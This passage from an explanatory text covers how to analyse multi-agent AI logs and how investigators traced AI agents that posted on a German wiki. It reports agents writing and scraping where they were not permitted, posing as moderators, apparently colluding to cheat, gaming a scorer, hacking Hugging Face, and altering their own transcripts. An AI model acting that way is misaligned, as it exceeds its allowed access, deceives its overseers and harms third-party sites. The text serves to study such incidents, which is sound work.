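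Finally, two analysts can work on the same log without consulting each other. The share of judgements on which they agree can be misleading if one answer is much more common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two analysts each mark 90 of 100 sentences as supported, and they agree on 84 of the 100. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so κ is only 0.11. Even a high κ means only that the analysts read the log in the same way, and both could have made the same mistake.

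### Language models as analysts

People often use language models to read logs that are too long or too numerous for a person to read. The usual test is to compare the model's labels with human labels, so it matters how well humans agree with each other.

Agreement among human annotators varies a lot with the question. Researchers studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. They sorted failures into 14 types and reached a κ of 0.88 by refining the definitions over repeated rounds. This figure shows that people can apply well-developed definitions consistently, but it is weaker evidence of how far analysts would agree without that preparation. It also doesn't measure the accuracy of the language-model judge that the researchers built on these definitions. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged, among other things, whether agents had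 properly established shared facts, for example by confirming a count before relying on it. Their agreement on this was only 0.398, measured with a version of κ for several raters.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compare a model with people more directly in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They studied 3,211 failed debates in which several agents discussed a question over more than one round. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, first summarized each debate's main errors and the evidence for them on a card, then helped sort the errors into types. For 200 debates, three people described what went wrong before they saw the list of types, then chose labels from it. About 93% of the errors they described fitted one of the detailed types.

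The automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.91 against the final human labels for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones, where 1 is an exact match. The human annotators agreed with each other at 0.82 and 0.73 on a different measure, the Jaccard index. For a single pair of label sets, a Jaccard index of J corresponds to an F1 of 2J / (1 + J), so the human figures convert to roughly 0.90 and 0.84. The model therefore seems to have agreed with the final labels about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

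This is encouraging, but neither measure corrects for chance. About 95% of the failed debates contained a failure to recover from an error, and 83% contained a problem with how the group reached its decision. An analyst who gave every debate those two labels without reading it would often be right.

Pitre and colleagues also looked for errors in 500 successful debates, using a labelling method that didn't reveal the outcome, and found at least one error in 91% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, so an analyst, human or model, who finds one in a failed run hasn't yet explained the failure. Groups kept a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. However, a group that never corrects a wrong framing will usually give a wrong answer, so this label comes close to restating the failure.

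Models can also miss that a run failed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that about 75% of failures produced no error message, only a plausible but useless answer. The paper notes that a judge given the final response and the history may wrongly call such a run a success because the correct answer appears somewhere in the trace.

Vineis and colleagues found a similar leniency when they asked a language model to rate the narratives in their study. Of the 23 direct narratives that both the model and a person rated, the model rated 83% positively overall and the person 22%. The model did better when it was given the structured report and judged only whether a narrative was faithful to it. Across all three methods, it caught 14 of the 16 narratives that people considered unfaithful to the trace. The published percentages imply that it also rejected about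 20 of the 70 that people accepted. The model can therefore help choose which narratives a person should review, but it is too unreliable to decide alone.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

A convincing explanation, one that readers accept, is often not faithful. A faithful explanation says only what the record supports, includes whatever would change the reader's conclusion, and would be different if the record were different. In Vineis and colleagues' study, people rated 73% of the direct narratives positively for covering the essential information, but judged 46% of them plainly unfaithful to the trace.

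Readers' ratings are a poor test of faithfulness, because readers usually can't compare the explanation with the record. In a study by Wai and colleagues, 31 people watched recordings of the tanks and rated MEASE's explanations, with median scores between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. One statement they rated was that the explanation "contains accurate information", but they couldn't tell from a recording of a battle what the agents had learned to do. The tanks kept winning when they followed MEASE's plan, which is much stronger evidence for MEASE.

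People can also fail to notice when an explanation helps them. In the first study by Boggess and colleagues, participants answered more questions correctly with the new summaries than with the older flowchart-style diagrams, but rated the summaries higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. The researchers suggest that this is because the diagrams looked more familiar. Asking readers to answer questions about the record, or to predict what the agents will do next, is therefore more informative than asking whether they are satisfied.

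The four-agent log does not establish that B swapped two digits or that D approved the answer without looking. Many readers would still prefer that story, which is shorter and easier to follow than the explanation in the table. An agent's own account of its reasons can be persuasive in the same way, which became a problem for analysts in the wiki investigation described in the next section.

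## How investigators explained the agents' use of a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found that AI agents, apparently from OpenAI, spent several weeks posting answers, requests and advice on DSE wiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers. The agents weren't meant to communicate there, since their task let them read the internet but not write on it.

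The researchers had been searching for agents on the open internet since the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the researchers asked a language model, Kimi K3, which kinds of software an agent might be able to write to, and its list included old wikis.

### What the record contained

Von Arx and colleagues found about 18,000 posts, most of them on DSE wiki, which the agents had signed with more than 3,700 names they chose themselves. The wiki's edit history showed the text and order of the posts and let the researchers restore most of the pages that a moderator had deleted. Public server logs showed the network addresses behind edits and page views. The researchers had record-only access, with no prompts, no chains of thought and no record of the agents' final answers.

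The number of names may differ from the number of agents, since agents can share a name or use several. Many names contain a date, such as "OAIResearchMar26", but each agent had apparently been told a different, randomly chosen date. An analyst who used those dates to order events would have placed some of the June posts in March.

The record also has gaps. DSE wiki reliably keeps only edits of more than 64 characters, and another site the agents used keeps only those of more than 100. A one-word reply like D's "correct" in the four-agent log might not have been kept. The published data include only the posts that the researchers attributed to agents and the moderators' deletions. This protects the wiki's human users, but readers can't use the data to check whether the researchers mistook people for agents or agents for people.

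The agents first managed to post on the DSE wiki on 24 May, when they left lists of useful links. On 16 June they began to message each other directly, and over the next week they made about 13,000 edits. They stopped on 22 June but returned briefly on 1 and 2 July.

### Were the writers AI agents?

This is a question of identity, which the observer has to settle before making any claim about contact or dependence between agents.

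The volume of posts is strong evidence that AI agents wrote them, since visitors had edited the wiki only 20 times in the previous decade. Von Arx and Byrd told Reuters that the writers also worked faster than people can, focused on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models, and called themselves and each other agents. The Indian Express published the Reuters report as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*.

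An ordinary spam program could also have posted thousands of times, but it would be unlikely to respond to events as these writers did. On 19 June, one of them noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ", which would survive longer. A person could have thought of this too, but people could hardly have written 13,000 posts in a week without software. The researchers still say they "believe" the content came from agents, which is appropriate because they inferred the source of each post.

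### Did the agents come from OpenAI?

About half of the names suggested a connection with OpenAI. This is weak evidence of one, since anyone can sign a post "OpenAIResearcher". Some of these writers also posed as the wiki's moderators, so we know they sometimes gave false identities.

The server data were more informative than the messages. About 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits on DSE wiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. Many other companies also rent computers from Azure, so these addresses narrow down the possible sources but don't identify one. But within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's tool for fetching web pages. In June alone, the researchers counted 380,901 requests from those addresses.

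The main rival explanation is that someone other than OpenAI ran the agents using OpenAI's models. A customer's agents might have used the same cloud service and fetching tool, and might have chosen the same names. The evidence that the agents used OpenAI's models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI ran them.

### Did OpenAI run the agents itself?

Von Arx and colleagues thought it unlikely that an outside customer had run the agents. OpenAI's Codex app, which runs coding agents in the cloud, offers no way to start machines automatically on this scale. A customer would have had to build its own system and pay for thousands of runs over about six weeks. The agents' questions looked like material for training or testing a model, but the researchers couldn't find them in any public test. They also argued that the safeguards OpenAI applies to customers would probably have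 blocked some of what the agents tried.

The investigators gave particular weight to visits from OpenAI. From 21 June, the wiki received visits that looked human from 13 addresses that public registries list under OpenAI's name, and very similar visits from another 42 addresses. The agents stopped posting the day after the first visit, having posted on 26 of the previous 30 days. The first version of the report called the visitors' addresses "OpenAI-related", and a later version attributes them to employees. For the 42 addresses without a stated registration, this attribution depends on how closely their browsing resembled that of the other 13.

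The visits are good evidence that people at OpenAI knew about the wiki. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI ran the agents, because its staff might have looked at the wiki after noticing a customer's agents there, and then cut the customer off. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers had to rely on other evidence, especially the scale of the activity and the nature of the questions.

The report says that OpenAI "likely" stopped the agents, which is an effect claim. The timing fits, but a training run or test could also have been due to end that day. Most of the visits are no help in deciding between these possibilities. On 26 June, four days after the agents stopped, 33 OpenAI addresses accounted for 30% of the page views that the researchers attributed to OpenAI employees.

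### What task did the agents have?

The researchers worked out the task from what the agents wrote about it. Each agent usually had to answer five questions by looking up information online. Some questions concerned public statistics, such as tobacco use in the United States in 1990. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question. It then had to wait more than 43 minutes without knowing what would come next, and would have only 65 seconds for the next question.

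This is a claim about the agents' instructions, which the record doesn't contain. The agents could have misunderstood their time limits, and the report describes the times only as what they "believed". Many posts describe the same arrangement, but the agents read the wiki, so some may have taken the description from earlier posts, and their own posts wouldn't be independent evidence. The topics are better supported, because agents asked for and posted answers to specific questions.

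The researchers couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or a test. If it was part of training and sharing answers had earned rewards, later agents might have been more inclined to share answers from the start, even if they had never read another agent's post.

Some of the similarity between agents also came from the task. Many agents received identical questions, so two could post the same answer without having been in contact.

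### Did the agents use one another's answers?

The record contains good evidence that some agents wrote for others to read. When one agent saw the moderator deleting pages, it posted a notice containing the words "If this page vanishes, try", followed by the name of the backup page. But in the shared-store experiment, agents rarely mentioned anyone else in their reasoning.

Some posts can be explained in another way. For example, an agent that split a compressed education dataset across several pages might have been storing it for its own later use.

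There is also good evidence of contact, because agents answered requests and referred to each other's posts. The page requests from ChatGPT's fetching tool add less evidence than one might expect from their number, because many agents probably used the same tool and its addresses don't identify which agent requested a page. An agent could also have requested a page to check that its own post had appeared.

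An exchange on 20 June gives some support to a dependence claim. One agent posted technical advice, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had followed the advice successfully. Like the repeated "421" in the four-agent log, the advice was so unusual that coincidence is unlikely. But the second agent could have been wrong when it reported that the method had worked.

It is less clear how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. They might have told one another about it, or, as Willison suggests, the model may have learned about the site during training. If it did, new agents would have known where to go before reading anything there, and their use of the same wiki would be another effect of a common cause. Willison says he would like OpenAI to confirm whether this happened.

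The report's strongest claim is that the agents cheated by using one another's work. They clearly had an opportunity, since an agent that found the next question and its answer on the wiki could use its 65 seconds to copy the answer instead of searching for it. But the record doesn't include any agent's submissions or scores, so people outside OpenAI can't tell whether the wiki improved the agents' results. OpenAI could compare the scores of agents that had read the wiki with those of agents that hadn't.

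Murtuza's corrected test found no sign of coordination in the wiki's edit log, so the case for it depends on what the agents wrote to each other.

The report calls the behaviour collusion, meaning cooperation to gain an advantage in a way the developers didn't intend. This is a claim about the agents' purpose, and the researchers say the agents' chains of thought would probably provide much more evidence about it.

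### How others extended the search

Other people began finding more sites within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that looks for such sites.

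Reuters reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups in an article that The Standard ran as *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Many of them looked for text identical to posts on the wiki, the same or similar names, or the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some also traced posts to Azure addresses.

A long string that appears on two sites at about the same time is good evidence of a link between them. A shared name is weaker evidence, as the two "eighth_term" entries showed. A shared topic is weaker still, because people also look up cancer statistics, and agents from another company could have a similar task. Even an exact match shows only that the posts probably came from the same group of agents, not that anyone read the post on the second site.

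The published counts range from about 10 to 55:

| Who counted | What they counted | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer | Sites where agents had left information | At least 10 |
| Swarmchasers | Sites with likely agent activity | At least 14 |
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit | Previously undisclosed sites that agents used from May to July | 18 |
| Von Arx's group | Previously unreported sites with credible finds | 23 |
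| Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company | Sites from which agents took data, March to 20 September | 55 |

Unlike the other figures, 55 is the number of sites where the agents were collecting data, most of it public. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these sites included the FBI's crime statistics and the Mayo Clinic. A site can be included even if no agent left a message on it.

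The other four counts were made on different dates and use different standards of evidence. Swarmchasers included sites with only a few posts, and Axios notes that many of the finds had not been independently confirmed and most of the new sites had not been traced to a company. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that the total was more than 10, and most had found the same core of wikis, text-storage sites and two universities' link shorteners.

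All the counts are also incomplete, and more checking can't fix this, because investigators who search for text from the German wiki will find only the sites where agents wrote similar things. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity both before and after the period in the original report.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also searched its own systems. According to Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, the foundation found unauthorised edits that it attributed to OpenAI's agents, mostly tests on practice pages. Other agents, probably also OpenAI's, had taken notes about their tasks, but this "did not appear to turn into coordination". The foundation had difficulty working out who was responsible for the activity, even with its own server logs.

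### What OpenAI has confirmed and disputed

Before the report came out, OpenAI said it couldn't respond to findings it hadn't seen, but its spokesperson told Reuters that the activity on the German site was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. By 10 September, Axios had reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the German wiki but none of the other sites. This acknowledgement is better evidence of where the agents came from than anything in the wiki's record.

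News reports don't always distinguish between the two incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) says OpenAI confirmed that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had also taken over the wiki. That contradicts OpenAI's earlier statement and the view of Von Arx and colleagues, who think the two groups of agents were probably separate.

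Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that an outside researcher described the activity on the wiki as attempted hacking, but OpenAI rejected that description based on its own analysis. OpenAI also denied a claim by Reuters' sources that its lawyers had discouraged a wider investigation.

It is unclear when OpenAI's leaders found out. Reuters' sources said officials had learned of the incident weeks before the report, while some employees appear from the server logs to have visited the wiki in June. Both could be true if the news took time to reach senior staff.

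OpenAI didn't directly answer Reuters' question about the number of sites. In a statement to ITPro, quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said it was still reviewing its agents' activity, starting with the most serious effects on other organisations. It said it had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, and was preparing a framework for reporting such incidents. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the link shorteners, told Reuters that OpenAI had since contacted it about "possible activity" there.

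These statements leave several of the report's questions open, including whether the agents were in training or taking a test, why they chose this wiki, and whether OpenAI deliberately stopped them on 22 June.

### An investigation with access to the agents' reasoning

The investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face had much better access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought.

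The two inquiries aren't a controlled comparison, because the agents had different tasks, used different channels, and probably belonged to separate groups. There may still be some connection. Messages on the July board often began with "zz", and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the wiki explains where this prefix came from. One group could have picked up the habit from the other through training or contact, or the same kind of model could have invented it twice.

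Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI kept the wiki outside the scope of the July inquiry. The period OpenAI chose began on 26 June, four days after the agents mostly stopped posting on the wiki, so the investigators could not examine the wiki as they did the July board. The dates alone don't show OpenAI's reason for choosing them, since they would also suit an inquiry into only the Hugging Face attack.

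The transcripts were most useful for explaining the agents' motives. The agents had to break into test programs and retrieve a code as proof, but mistakes in the test made the task impossible for many of them. Within hours, the agents on the board had found a way to produce the codes without doing the tasks. They kept working because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never set up this check.

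An observer who knew the real scoring rules, but not what the agents believed, would have struggled to explain why they carried on. The same mistaken belief helps to explain the attack. The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though an outsider might easily have assumed they wanted the answers. The messages alone would have revealed part of this, because agents also discussed the scorer on the board. The transcripts also show what agents thought as they decided to join. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

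The transcripts also give better evidence of contact, because they show when an agent first read the board, even if it hadn't yet written anything. On the wiki, an agent that only read would appear as one more request from a shared address.

Delegation left more evidence in the messages because agents gave each other assignments in writing. One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its reasoning shows that it had decided to delegate work instead of doing everything itself. To see how far its influence spread, the investigators examined a random sample of 30 agents' runs. Nine had received work from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

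Some agents agreed to experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Many of them may have had little to lose, so this was not necessarily self-sacrifice. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had nearly used up their budget, and one recruiter told an agent that it would lose "NO scoring value" because the scorer would reject its result anyway. An agent that accepts this argument might be generous, or it might think it loses nothing by helping. Perrault and Wilder's alternative explanation, that the agents merely had the same goals, also remains possible.

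The investigators also concluded that the group reached milestones its members couldn't have reached alone. This is a claim about the effect of coordination, and they word it more cautiously in their detailed account, saying that even an agent with much more time "likely" couldn't have done the same. A firmer conclusion would require comparing the group with similar agents that couldn't communicate.

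### What remained uncertain

Even with this access, the record was incomplete. The agents used other, smaller message boards, and the data missed a small part of their activity. Wijk and colleagues had to go back to OpenAI twice, first to clarify how it had put together the data and then to get a fuller set of transcripts. They reconstructed the timestamps in their charts, and these timestamps may contain small errors. They don't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

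The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" meant a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it usually referred to an agent. Until then, they could have mistaken an instruction from one influential agent for the whole group's plan.

Altered transcripts were a more serious problem. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had made the record misstate what it had done. All the alterations they found were small, but they may have missed others. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, and they showed little interest in altering their chains of thought. An investigator could therefore look for places where an agent's reasoning didn't match its recorded actions.

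Another difficulty was that no small team could read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". One investigator called the models "very credulous". Credulity is a particular problem here because agents on the board often reported their own success and tried to persuade others. If a model accepts such a report as fact, the investigators may repeat it in their account.

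AI analysts can also miss things. Anthropic used an agent to search 141,000 transcripts for incidents involving its own models. According to ITPro, the search missed a set of transcripts from agents that had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident only in August, while preparing material for METR.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what the investigators published, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so they had to paraphrase others. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from allowing such inquiries affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Readers can check the wiki researchers' claims against the published posts but have to rely on the investigators' account for most of the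 July transcripts.
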